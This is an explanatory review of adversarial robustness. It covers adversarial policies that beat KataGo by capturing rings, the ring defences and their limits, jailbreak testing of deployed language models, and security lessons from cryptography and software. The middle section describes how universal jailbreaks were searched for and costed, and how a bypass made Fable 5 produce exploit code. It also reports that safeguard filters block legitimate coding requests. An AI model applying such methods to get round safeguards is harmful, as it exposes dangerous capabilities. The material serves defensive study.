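Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a program to beat KataGo without being good at Go (*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, 2023, first released in 2022). They could run KataGo's network on any position but did not use its parameters or gradients. Their attacker started from random parameters and trained by playing against frozen copies of KataGo. It learned only from its own moves, so that it would not just imitate KataGo, and its search used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The untrained attacker would have lost every game against the full program, so the researchers started with an early, weak version of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as the attacker improved.

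A Go game ends when both players pass, and the first attacker learned to get KataGo to pass while the attacker was ahead under the computer scoring rules. This worked in 99.9% of games, but only when KataGo played with little or no search. Training the attacker took 0.13% as much computation as training KataGo. After the researchers added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early, the attacker lost all 1,000 test games.

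Repeating the training against the corrected program produced a very different attacker and took about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. The new attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the original KataGo at 4,096 search steps per move, where each step examines roughly one more position. KataGo at that setting is already much stronger than the best human players.

The attacker beats KataGo, and KataGo beats professionals, but amateurs could beat the attacker. This is good evidence that the attacker had found a specific weakness in KataGo and was not just a stronger player trained with less compute.

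### Stones in a ring

The attacker gets KataGo to build a large, closed ring of stones around a small group of the attacker's stones. The attacker then surrounds the ring from outside and captures it, which decides the game. For most of the game, KataGo estimates its chance of winning at above 99%. The estimate often drops sharply only one move before the capture, too late to prevent it. Even an amateur could prevent this by capturing the small group inside the ring first.

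Nobody is sure why networks misjudge rings, but Wu gives a plausible explanation. A group is safe if it encloses two separate empty points, called eyes, because the opponent cannot fill both at once. A false eye does not protect the group. Players usually check the four diagonal neighbours of the empty point and judge the eye false if the opponent holds two or more. This shortcut fails for a ring, because the stones beside the eye may stay connected through the rest of the ring. KataGo's network has probably learned shortcuts that work for ordinary groups and applies them to rings, which are very rare in its practice games.

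More search made KataGo harder to beat but did not remove the weakness. The attacker still won 82% of games when KataGo used a million search steps per move and 72% when it used ten million, which takes over an hour per move on a good home computer. The 72% figure comes from only 50 games, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 58% to 84%. The weakness probably persists because search relies on the same network to evaluate the positions it reaches. Search can correct the network's error only by looking far enough ahead to reach a position that the network evaluates correctly.

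A person can carry out the attack too. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned it by studying the attacker's games and then won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo player on a public server, without help from a computer. The expert even won after giving KataGo nine stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would beat virtually anyone. *Adversarial policies in Go*, the project's website, describes the strategy as simple enough for an amateur to copy.

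People have since used the attack against several other leading programs, including Leela Zero and Tencent's FineArt. The attacking program, which was trained against KataGo, did much worse against other programs, winning 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. People understood the idea and could adapt it to a new opponent, while the program still chose moves as if its opponent would reply like KataGo.

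Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo for about three years by then, and as far as Wang and colleagues knew, none of them had exploited the weakness. They also found that attacks on the latest version did not work well against a much earlier one, and vice versa. So KataGo's weaknesses changed as it became stronger, but it still had some.

### Three defences

From December 2022, KataGo's developers started 0.08% of its practice games from positions in which a ring attack was already under way. This is a mild form of adversarial training, the method behind the most robust image classifiers. By May 2023 the original attacker lost all 50 games against a version using only 32 search steps per move. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against the new versions, and it won 47% of games at 4,096 steps.

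In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences more thoroughly by training new attackers against each finished program, as a real opponent could.

The first defence tested was KataGo's own, which by then had been running for longer and included a wider range of ring positions. The second defence ran for nine rounds. In each round, an attacker trained to beat the current program, and the program then trained to beat that attacker while still playing most of its games against itself.

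For the third defence, Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program based on a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. They chose this design because KataGo's convolutional network mostly combines information from neighbouring points, and Wu had suggested that such a network might learn to judge whether a group is safe by a local test that fails for large groups. With 32,768 steps per move, the new program played at about the level of the best humans and won two of three games against professionals.

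The table shows how well the attackers did. The last column gives each attacker's total training time in days on one V100 graphics processor, including the training of any earlier attacker it started from.

| Program attacked | Search steps per move | Attacker's win rate | Attacker's training (GPU-days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, June 2022, undefended | 4,096 | 97% | 2,223 |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% | 4,476 |
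| KataGo, December 2023 | 65,536 | 27% | 4,476 |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 4,096 | 75% | 3,671 |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% | 3,671 |
| Nine-round defence, final attacker | 65,536 | 42% | 7,337 |
| Nine-round defence, separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% | 1,401 |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% | 2,632 |

Every attacker in the table won by capturing a ring, though the rings differed in size and in the stones inside them. People would find these differences subtle and could defend against each attack about as easily as the others.

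The nine-round program quickly learned to win more than 95% of its games against each attacker used in its training, but it remained vulnerable to new ones. It also became weaker at ordinary Go, although the rules of the game do not require a trade-off between robustness and strength. At 4,096 steps, it lost 66% of games to the undefended version from which its training had started.

The vision transformer was also vulnerable, so convolutional networks are probably not the cause, or at least not the only one. Even the original attacker, which had never played a transformer, won 2.5% of games against it at 512 steps. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play instead. A program that plays only against an equally strong copy of itself may develop bad habits that neither side exploits.

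### How much harder the attacks became

The defences made attacks harder. Against the nine-round program, the separately trained attacker won 81% of games at 512 search steps but only 4% at 4,096, and further training stopped helping. The 2022 attacker, by contrast, had quickly learned to beat undefended KataGo at higher levels of search.

KataGo's own defence has a less consistent record. *Beyond the Board*, FAR.AI's summary of the research, interprets the drop from 65% to 27% at higher search as a sign that attacks had become harder to execute against the December 2023 version. But the May 2024 version, after five more months of defensive training, lost 56% of its games at the same level of search, to an attacker that had needed less computation. The December version probably lost less often because its attacker was less effective, not because it was more robust, in which case 27% understated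 how often a capable opponent could beat it.

It is also unclear how to compare the computation used for attack and defence. The attacker that beat the May 2024 version had used 9% as much computation as KataGo, but most of KataGo's training was for playing well, not for resisting attacks. The nine-round program allows a better comparison because the computation used for its defence can be counted separately. By the researchers' figures, the nine rounds added about 6,600 GPU-days of training, including that of the practice attackers, while the new attacker that beat the program at 512 steps took 1,401.

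In those rounds, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computation as learning to resist them. A defender who already has an attack can therefore block it with relatively little computation, but finding attacks that nobody has used yet takes much more. Tseng and colleagues conclude that attackers have the advantage, but they think faster ways of generating varied attacks might allow a full defence.

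### Too little practice or a missing concept

These results may only show that KataGo was never competent at rings. Rings almost never occur when strong programs play each other, so the network has had little practice with them. On this reading, the results don't refute the idea that competence brings robustness. The success of defences against known attacks fits this. Wu says that after the extra training, KataGo correctly judges the vast majority of the positions it used to get wrong.

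The other reading is that such examples don't teach the network the missing concept. A person can usually understand why a ring is different after seeing a few cases. By May 2024, KataGo had trained on extra examples for about 17 months, but a new variation on the ring still beat it. Wu notes that positions can vary in many ways, such as how many groups are fighting, how large their eyes are and how many empty points each group has left. There are so many combinations that some will always be missing from the training data. He calls the research problem "still unsolved".

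The two readings agree about why the weakness arose but differ about whether more practice would remove it. So far the evidence favours the second reading, that it would not, at least for the amounts of practice people have tried. General improvement did not remove the weakness either. KataGo still had it in May 2024, when its total training computation was nearly double that of the version first attacked.

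Tseng and colleagues also trained an attacker that did not use a ring, and it beat the December 2023 version of KataGo in 91% of games at 512 steps. KataGo gave away two stones for no benefit. Its play relied on capturing one back, but a rule against repeating an earlier position made the recapture illegal, even though its training had included that rule. This attack worked less well when KataGo searched more. Together with the ring and the passing trick, it makes three separate weaknesses in a program that is much stronger than any human in ordinary play. If each is a local lack of competence, then extraordinary overall ability is a poor guide to where such gaps remain.

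### Newer networks and other games

KataGo has changed a great deal since these tests. Its training site records that the project began using a larger and very strong network in April 2026, and AI Sensei's *Transformers are here* announced a move to transformer networks later in the year. Neither study covered these networks, and there seems to be no published attack on them, so it is unknown how easily a newly trained attacker would beat them. Shin's victories do not help answer this. In his first, he reduced the open space early and protected his handicap lead, which is a normal way to play with extra stones.

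Mixing convolutional and transformer layers may make a Go network less vulnerable. Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, alternated the two types of layer, which reduced the original attack's chance of success from 70.44% to 23.91% in a test based on 24 games from the first study. But they did not train a new attacker against their network, and KataGo's first defence had also looked good until someone trained a new attacker against it.

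Evidence from other games is thinner. Before the Go studies, Gleave and others had trained attackers to beat simulated humanoid robots, but those robots performed below human level, so they could have failed because they lacked skill. In chess, *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) describes opponents for networks that predict the next move. One opponent always picks the legal move most likely to draw an illegal reply. This tests whether a network has learned the rules, which is a much lower standard than KataGo's level of play.

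Some poker and Stratego programs are trained with methods designed to approximate a strategy that no opponent can exploit, instead of only learning to beat the current version of themselves. One such program has beaten professional poker players, and another method works for Stratego, which has vastly more possible lines of play than Go. Both research groups suggest trying these methods in Go, where they might find and remove weaknesses like the ring without anyone supplying examples.

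## Have the safeguards of deployed AI models become harder to break?

KataGo's developers devoted a tiny share of its practice games to its known weakness. Leading AI companies have put far more into stopping jailbreaks, so their products are a better test of whether money and engineering reduce brittleness. In the month before it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, for example, Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on the model's safeguards by moving staff from other teams.

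### Layers of defence and their cost

Most leading developers now combine refusal training with filters that check the user's requests and the model's answers. Some also monitor the model's hidden reasoning. Their staff search past conversations for misuse, ban accounts, pay outsiders to report jailbreaks and fix the weaknesses they learn of. An attacker who gets past one layer may still fail at the next.

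According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company deliberately sets its filters to block some requests that are probably harmless, and it made this safety margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. This mainly affects programmers and security staff, whose ordinary work can resemble an attacker's. An older model answers the blocked requests, which reduces the disruption. But Anthropic did not report how often the filters block legitimate users, so it is difficult to tell how much of a gain in robustness comes from better detection and how much from blocking more legitimate requests.

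### From ten minutes to seven hours

The best-known evidence of improvement comes from the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which UK AISI published in December 2025. AISI's experts attacked two leading systems, released six months apart, until they found a universal jailbreak for requests about biological misuse in each. This took 10 minutes of expert time for the first system and over 7 hours for the second, about 40 times as long. The experts had also succeeded against every other system they had tested.

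The 40-fold figure partly reflects the difference between copying an attack and inventing one. Against the first system, the expert only had to find and apply a weakness that was already public, and the 10 minutes exclude the time someone else spent discovering it. The second system required a new attack. That is still a real gain, because amateurs can copy a public attack, and UK AISI expects that a novice would need far longer than its expert to develop a new one. But the ratio compares two example systems and is not an industry average.

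The added safeguards also did little to make a successful attack less useful. UK AISI's jailbreaks produced answers about as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards.

The same team later needed about six hours to get hacking advice from OpenAI's newest chatbot in the spring of 2026, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). In December 2025, Davies had said that getting a model to comply with harmful requests outside biology took only 10 minutes. Strong protection may therefore have spread to hacking, although the two figures may not come from comparable tests.

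Attackers' tools have improved too. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Such a tool could reduce the hours an expert needs to break a model even if the model hasn't changed, so measurements of that time can go out of date quickly. The institute's updates up to late October 2026 don't report a repeat of the 40-fold comparison.

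### Uneven progress and open-weight models

According to Davies, a jailbreak took 5 hours for biological misuse, about 30 times as long as for other harmful content. Safeguards also varied by developer. UK AISI found that some very recent systems could be broken with basic jailbreaks that anyone could look up, while others took specialists many hours. Protection could be uneven even within one subject, and models answered some harmful requests without any jailbreak.

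The safeguards of open-weight models, whose developers publish the parameters for anyone to download, have improved least. Users can train away the refusals and switch off the filters, and developers cannot repair copies that people have already downloaded. Davies reported that open-weight models were 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones.

The Chinese company DeepSeek publishes some of the strongest open-weight models. Fortune (2025) reported that its R1 model had failed all 50 jailbreak tests run by researchers from Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania. More than a year later, *Security Stress Test*, a FAR.AI study by Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026), tested the built-in safeguards of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a much more capable model. Attackers with little skill succeeded 98% to 100% of the time in every area tested, including weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and terrorism.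 A public jailbreak for the model's predecessor still worked without modification.

Developers might defend open-weight models by removing dangerous material from the training data, so that the model never learns what a jailbreak would otherwise expose. In October 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that this worked in open-weight models of proteins without removing much else. But the protection did not necessarily last if someone trained the model further, so an attacker who has the missing data may be able to restore the knowledge.

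### Four models under the same attacks

Until 2026, most comparisons between companies relied on different tests or on the companies' own accounts. In July, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (*AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026) ran the same set of attacks against the flagship models of four companies. They broke known jailbreaks into 67 components and combined these into 1,500 attacks. A program chose 1,000 of the combinations at random, and an experienced attacker put together the other 500.

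The researchers tested the attacks on 360 harmful requests in five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. They counted an attack as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of the requests in any one area. To save money, they first tried each attack on a few requests and ran the full test only on the promising ones.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert attacks | Average cost of finding one at random | Modelled cost of finding one, by area |
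|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 | $102 to $206 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 | $307 to $581 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found | Over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found | Over $14,200 |

The modelled costs for Grok and Gemini leave out biology, where the cost estimate found no universal jailbreak for either. Even the developers with the weakest safeguards overall seem to have protected biology better than other areas, which agrees with UK AISI's finding. The expert's help mattered a great deal, since about 77% of the expert's attacks on Grok were universal in at least one area, compared with 6% of the random ones.

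The average cost is simply the total spent on a model divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found. A real attacker needs only one, so Timm and colleagues also modelled someone who works through the attacks in random order. This attacker tries each one on 8 requests, drops it if it fails on more than half, and otherwise tests it on 95 more. The attacker stops at the first attack that proves reliable. The expected cost is

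c × (8 + 95s) × (N/W) × r

where c is the average price of one attempt and s is the average chance that an attack survives the first check. N is the number of attacks in the pool and W is the expected number that would pass both checks, so N/W is roughly how many the attacker must work through. The last term, r, corrects for near-duplicates. It equals 1 if the successful attacks are all different and rises if they are variations on one idea, because a single idea is harder to come across by chance than several.

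If no attack works, W is close to zero and the formula gives an infinite cost, so Timm and colleagues set W to 3. If the pool produced three successes on average, the chance of seeing none would be e⁻³, or about 5%. Setting W to 3 gives the figure of $14,200, which they treat as a minimum with 95% confidence, provided that a universal jailbreak exists.

The minimum is the same wherever the search found nothing, including biology on Grok and Gemini, so it reflects the size of the search more than the strength of a particular model. By the formula, a pool ten times as large with no successes would have raised it about tenfold. FAR.AI claims a more than hundredfold spread by comparing this minimum with Grok's $58, which comes from the other method. In every area but biology, using modelled costs for all models, the two strong models cost at least 69 times as much to break as Grok and at least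 24 times as much as Gemini. The true gaps could be much larger.

The dollar figures also depend on other assumptions. An attacker who skipped the quick first check would pay $719 to $954 for Grok and $1,900 to $6,200 for Gemini. The models ranked in the same order under every set of assumptions the researchers tried, so the ranking is more reliable than the dollar figures.

All of these prices cover only what the companies charge for using their models. They assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's software and leave out the labour of building it. In a sample checked by people, the automated judge missed 23.6% of the successful jailbreaks and wrongly flagged 2.3% of the failures. The miss rate is based entirely on answers from Gemini and an earlier version of Grok. People also checked 200 answers from earlier Claude and GPT models but found no successes, so the judge's miss rate for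 those models is unknown. The researchers did not check whether the harmful answers were accurate.

The test's most important limit is that it used only attacks fixed in advance. It left out attacks that adapt to the target's responses, which take more resources to run but can be especially effective against the strongest models. Gleave told The Cognitive Revolution that the test was deliberately not the hardest possible.

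### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5

The US government restricted Anthropic's Fable 5 three days after its release because of a reported jailbreak. Anthropic had released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners for defensive security work. Mythos 5's predecessor, Mythos Preview, was so good at finding software flaws that Anthropic considered it unsafe for general release, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75*.

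Researchers at Amazon then reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The model had identified several software vulnerabilities and written code showing how to exploit one of them. On 12 June the government used its export-control powers to bar foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from both versions. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality quickly enough, so it suspended access for everyone.

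Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reports that the government first relaxed its order to let more than 100 US companies and federal agencies use Mythos 5, then lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day with a new filter. Anthropic says the filter blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also stops harmless requests more often during routine coding.

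Anthropic and its critics disagreed about how serious the bypass was. Anthropic tested weaker models, including some from competitors, and found that several could identify the same vulnerabilities and every model it tried could produce the same demonstration code. It concluded that the bypass had exposed only routine defensive work inside the safety margin, and none of the abilities that set Mythos apart. According to F5, a security company, Anthropic's position is that every deployed model is open to narrow jailbreaks of this kind, so they should not be grounds for a recall. In an account on Simon Willison's Weblog (2026), the security researcher Katie Moussouris went further and argued that the controls harmed US cyber defence.

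David Sacks, who had recently left his post as White House AI adviser, defended the government's concern in a statement quoted in *Export Control for Fable and Mythos* (2026) on Michael Tsai's blog. He argued that because Fable is Mythos with guardrails, a failure of the guardrails would give Mythos's hacking abilities to people who should not have them.

These arguments are compatible, because Sacks was describing what a complete failure of the safeguards would expose and Anthropic was describing what the reported bypass did expose. Anthropic has the better evidence about what the bypass exposed, though it had an obvious interest in the outcome and ran the comparison itself. If much weaker models can do the same thing, the bypass gave attackers little they didn't already have. But the safeguards still failed, and the failure came to light within three days of release. Anthropic itself says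 it is probably impossible to make any model fully robust to jailbreaks.

The dispute was hard to settle partly because companies and governments had no agreed way to rate a jailbreak. Anthropic has since proposed scoring each one on how much more it lets the user do than existing tools, how many harmful tasks it works for, how little effort it takes and how easily others could find it. The Amazon bypass and a universal jailbreak would get very different scores on this scale, though each would count as one successful attack in a simple tally.

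The episode also shows how quickly a company can repair a known weakness when it has to. A filter trained on one reported technique will do well against that technique, so the 99% figure is little evidence of how well it will block the next one. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Fable and the State of AI* (2026) argues that restricting a single model does not help anyway, because capabilities are rising across the industry.

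### Models released since September

There seem to be no published results from UK AISI's expert tests or FAR.AI's leaderboard on the safeguards of models released since September 2026. OpenAI says new training methods have made GPT-6 Astra "significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol", but this is its own assessment.

F5 ranks more models, using its own attacks. In F5's *AI Insights August 2026* (2026), Fable 5 entered the ranking at the top and Grok 4.5 at the bottom, which agrees with FAR.AI. A later edition of F5's *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* put Grok 4.7 third and Fable 5.1 seventh. Grok's developer may have fixed its worst weaknesses within months, which would fit the view that security depends mainly on effort. But Fable's fall is harder to explain that way, and a ranking that changes so much may depend heavily on which attacks F5 uses.

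### Investment or untried attacks

In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, FAR.AI interprets its results as reflecting developers' choices. A more sceptical interpretation is that a model with no recorded failures has only resisted the attacks tried on it.

The sceptical reading cannot easily explain the differences between the four models, because they all faced the same attacks. Differences in capability probably don't explain them either, since UK AISI found only a weak correlation between capability and robustness. The history of the two strong developers fits FAR.AI's reading better. Anthropic introduced its layered filters in May 2025 and OpenAI followed in July. *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* (2025) reports that FAR.AI still found critical vulnerabilities in both companies' safeguards later that year and helped to fix them. After about another year of work,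 FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for either company's flagship model in its standard test. The tests were different, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

Two versions of Grok allow a smaller comparison within one company. Ten of the expert's attacks were universal for biology on Grok 4.3, and none were on Grok 4.5. In each of the other four areas, about as many attacks or more worked on Grok 4.5 as on Grok 4.3. A general increase in ability should have made attacks harder in all five areas, so the improvement looks more like the result of targeted work on biology, although the test cannot show what the developer changed.

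But the sceptics are right that a model can score zero in a test and still be breakable. In August 2026 Barton-Cooper and Gleave reported that someone had found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol, which had withstood all 1,500 of FAR.AI's attacks, and had used the jailbreak to get help with cyberattacks. The chatbot that UK AISI broke in about six hours was probably GPT-5.5, for which FAR.AI's test also found no universal jailbreak. Even at $500 an hour, six hours of an expert's time would cost $3,000, well below the $14,200 minimum. That minimum applies only to an attacker who searches as FAR.AI did, and a skilled person may have a much cheaper method. Published defences have failed in the same way when researchers adapted their attacks to them.

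Investment has probably made safeguards strong enough to stop low-effort, public attacks and to withstand experts for several hours. There is no good evidence yet that it has achieved more. Those hours can still matter a great deal, since few people have the necessary skill and the company may notice repeated attempts and ban the account.

An attacker who fails with Fable 5 can also turn to a less protected closed model or download an open-weight one. Similarly, when Timm and colleagues needed a model that would write harmful requests for their test, they used a jailbroken copy of DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

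Strong safeguards on the most capable models therefore mainly prevent misuse of abilities that less protected models do not yet have. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, estimated in 2026 that DeepSeek-V4-Pro was about 8 months behind the most capable models. The UK AI Security Institute estimated that leading open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind in hacking, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. It considers such a delay useful time for society to prepare. But a developer's safeguards provide that time only if every closed model with the same abilities is equally hard to break, and in July 2026 two of the four flagship models were easier to break than the others.

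## Did cryptography and software become more secure as they matured?

Schneier expected machine learning security to stabilise as cryptography did, and FAR.AI's most hopeful scenario involved defences as hard to break as the best modern ciphers. Pessimists use the same comparison, because published defences for language models fall far short of that standard. Cryptography became much more secure during the twentieth century, and some software has improved too, but in both fields the improvement came from particular changes in method and would not have come with age alone.

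### How ciphers became hard to break

For most of history, codebreakers had the advantage. The Vigenère cipher, which shifts each letter by an amount that depends on a repeating keyword, was considered unbreakable for about three centuries before Charles Babbage and Friedrich Kasiski worked out how to break it. Polish and British codebreakers read messages from Germany's Enigma machines. Even in the 1980s, cryptographers often broke new ciphers quickly. Japanese researchers published one called FEAL in 1987, and another cryptographer broke its first version within about a year.

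The Data Encryption Standard (DES), which the US government adopted in 1977, lasted much longer. It scrambles data in 16 rounds using a 56-bit secret key, and its algorithm was public. By the early 1990s, researchers had found attacks that took fewer steps than trying every key, but these required trillions of blocks of known text encrypted with the same key. The short key was a bigger problem. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, built a machine for under $250,000 that tried about 90 billion keys per second. It could try all 2⁵⁶ keys in about nine days, and it found the correct one in 56 hours.

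The US standards agency NIST held an open competition to replace DES. Cryptographers, including the rival designers, spent about two years attacking the 15 entries, and the winner became the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES) in 2001. Its shortest keys have 128 bits, and the 1998 machine would need about 10²⁰ years to try them all. The best-known shortcut against the full cipher, published in 2011, cuts that work to roughly a quarter.

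Cryptographers had also lacked a precise account of what encryption should achieve. Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali supplied one in 1982. In an equivalent version, an attacker chooses two messages, receives an encrypted copy of one of them, picked at random, and guesses which it is. The encryption is secure if

|P(correct guess) − ½|

is negligible for every attacker with a feasible amount of computing power. This covers attacks that nobody has invented yet.

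Cryptographers could then prove that breaking certain schemes is at least as hard as solving a well-studied mathematical problem. Michael Rabin gave an early proof of this kind, called a reduction, in 1979. His scheme uses a number n that is the product of two large secret primes. The sender writes the message as a number, squares it, divides the result by n, and transmits the remainder. To read the message without the primes, an attacker needs a method for finding square roots of such remainders.

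Someone with that method could pick a random number r, compute the remainder when r² is divided by n, and use the method to find a square root s of that remainder. There are normally four possible roots, and the remainder doesn't reveal which one r was, so half the time s is neither r nor −r. The highest common factor of r − s and n is then one of the secret primes. For example, if n is 77 and r is 10, the remainder is 23. If the method returns 32, the difference is 22, and its highest common factor with 77 is 11. Anyone who can read the messages can therefore factor n, which people have tried and failed to do quickly for large numbers.

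A reduction depends on an assumption, such as that factoring is hard, which nobody has proved. AES has no such reduction, and people trust it because it has survived so many attacks. But AES is one of the designs that lasted, and many others failed. MD5, a widely used method of fingerprinting files, dates from 1991 and was broken in 2004. SIKE, a candidate for a new encryption standard, was broken in 2022 by an attack that took about an hour on one processor core, although cryptographers had been studying its basic design for 11 years.

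When a cipher has no serious shortcut, the defender has an enormous advantage. Lengthening an AES key from 128 to 256 bits raises the number of rounds from 10 to 14, which adds about 40% to the user's work, but it multiplies the number of keys an attacker must try by 2¹²⁸, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸.

### What AI found in 2026

AI has recently made the search for shortcuts faster. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described two attacks that its researchers found using Claude Mythos Preview. One significantly weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme that NIST was considering as a standard. The other improved an existing attack on a version of AES-128 with seven rounds instead of the usual ten. According to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Says Claude Found New Attacks on HAWK and Reduced-Round AES*, the HAWK research took the model about 60 hours, and neither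 result affected any system in use.

Cryptographers attack candidates and shortened ciphers to learn how much safety margin a design has, so these results are a normal part of the process. It is also easier to judge whether a cryptographic attack has succeeded than whether a jailbreak has. The cryptographer Matthew Green explains on his blog, Cryptography Engineering (2026), that anyone can run the code for a full break and see whether it recovers keys and forges signatures. A modest speed-up like the AES result is harder to check.

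On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so fixing a program's code will not remove them. They do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which are designed to resist quantum computers and rely on different mathematics. The companies said the findings were not an immediate threat to the public. They did not name the algorithms and are withholding their methods.

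Outsiders therefore cannot judge how serious the weaknesses are. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) notes that even the US government's notices of 2 December were hard to reconcile. Three agencies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), found no immediate and widespread threat, but in a separate notice the NSA called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information.

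The December findings weaken the argument that long use shows an algorithm is secure. According to the joint statement, cryptographic systems "earn trust by surviving repeated attempts to break them", but the flaws were present throughout those attempts. Surviving weak attacks is limited evidence that a cipher or a classifier is strong.

However, the response shows what a mature field can do about a flaw. NIST had already standardised replacements, and both companies plan to finish moving their own systems to them in the first half of 2027. Machine learning has no robust image classifier ready to replace the vulnerable ones.

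In July, Green had called this an ideal time for AI to get good at breaking ciphers, because the world was already replacing its older public-key algorithms, which let people communicate privately without first sharing a secret (quoted in Willison, 2026). He made an exception for a world in which AI undermines all the hard problems that such algorithms rely on. Minicrypt is theorists' name for a hypothetical world in which ordinary ciphers are possible but public-key cryptography is not.

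### Flaws in an ageing operating system

Software has no measure of strength comparable to key length, so researchers often count reported flaws instead. Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, could not rule out that people keep finding flaws in a program at a constant rate for years. If they do, finding and repairing flaws does little to reduce the number that remain.

*Milk or Wine* (Ozment and Schechter, 2006) examined whether OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers have long given priority to security, became more secure as it aged. The study traced 140 flaws reported between May 1998 and November 2005 back to the versions that introduced them. At the start of that period, 87 of the flaws were already in the code. Reports of these older flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second. Ozment and Schechter fitted a model and estimated that people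 were finding an old flaw every 20 days at the start and every 42 days at the end. They also estimated that 67.6% of the old flaws had been found, which would leave about 40.

OpenBSD's old code seemed to improve with age, but slowly. It took at least 2.6 years to find half of the old flaws. Shi, Zou and colleagues later extended the study to 2020 and added nine years of data on Firefox in *Does OpenBSD and Firefox’s Security Improve with Time?* The number of known flaws per line of code generally fell in both programs. In newly written code it rose and fell without a clear trend, so the improvement came mainly from repairing old code. The newest versions may also have looked more secure than they were, because people had had less time to find their flaws.

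These figures don't account for how hard people looked for flaws or how skilled they were. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model found a flaw in OpenBSD dating from 1998, when Ozment and Schechter's data begin. An attacker could use the flaw to crash a machine over the internet. People inspecting the code had missed it for 27 years, but a thousand runs of the model, costing less than $20,000 in total, found it and several dozen other problems. Reports may therefore have declined earlier partly because the remaining flaws were too subtle for people to find.

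### Ruling out whole classes of flaws

Developers can also prevent many flaws at once by choosing a different programming language. In a memory error, a program reads or writes outside the memory reserved for it, which can let an attacker take control. Shi and colleagues found that such errors were common in both OpenBSD and Firefox, and attributed this to the programming languages C and C++, which leave memory management largely to the programmer. Memory-safe languages such as Rust and Java prevent most of these errors automatically. Google reported in 2024 that memory errors had fallen from 76% of Android's security flaws in 2019 to 24%, after it began writing most new code in memory-safe languages while leaving most of the old code in place.

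Memory-safe languages still allow some memory errors, because code that controls hardware has to handle memory directly and the languages let programmers bypass the checks to do this. Carlini and colleagues describe one such error in a program that separates cloud customers who share a computer. The model could not turn this flaw into a working attack. Memory safety also does not prevent logic bugs, in which a program breaks an unwritten rule about how it should behave. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) explains that these bugs rarely cause the kinds of failure that automated tools detect.

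Formal verification can rule out more, because it produces a computer-checked mathematical proof that a program always has a stated property. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) says that this used to take years of expert work. The proof for seL4, the core of a small operating system, took 20 person-years. In October 2026, Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, in some cases after fixing bugs it found.

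According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), these proofs cover only 239 test programs, with inputs under 64 MB, on a mathematical model of one type of processor and operating system. Within those limits, no input can cause a crash or a memory error. That is a much broader guarantee than a robustness certificate, which covers small changes to a single image.

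*AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, November 2026) reported proofs about the code that protects messages in Signal, a private messaging app. AI agents at Google DeepMind wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof. People have to trust only the program that checks the proofs and about 26,000 lines that state what the code should do and how the processor behaves.

Errors in those trusted lines could still make a correct proof misleading, and a library proven never to crash can still return the wrong answer. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the hard part becomes choosing what to prove and how to model the system.

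### A hundred thousand flaws in a year

Meanwhile, the number of newly recorded flaws has risen sharply. According to KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026), the security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 for the year by 13 November 2026. Another count, a day later, was 97,664, compared with 48,150 in all of 2025. VulnCheck attributes most of the growth to people using AI to search for flaws.

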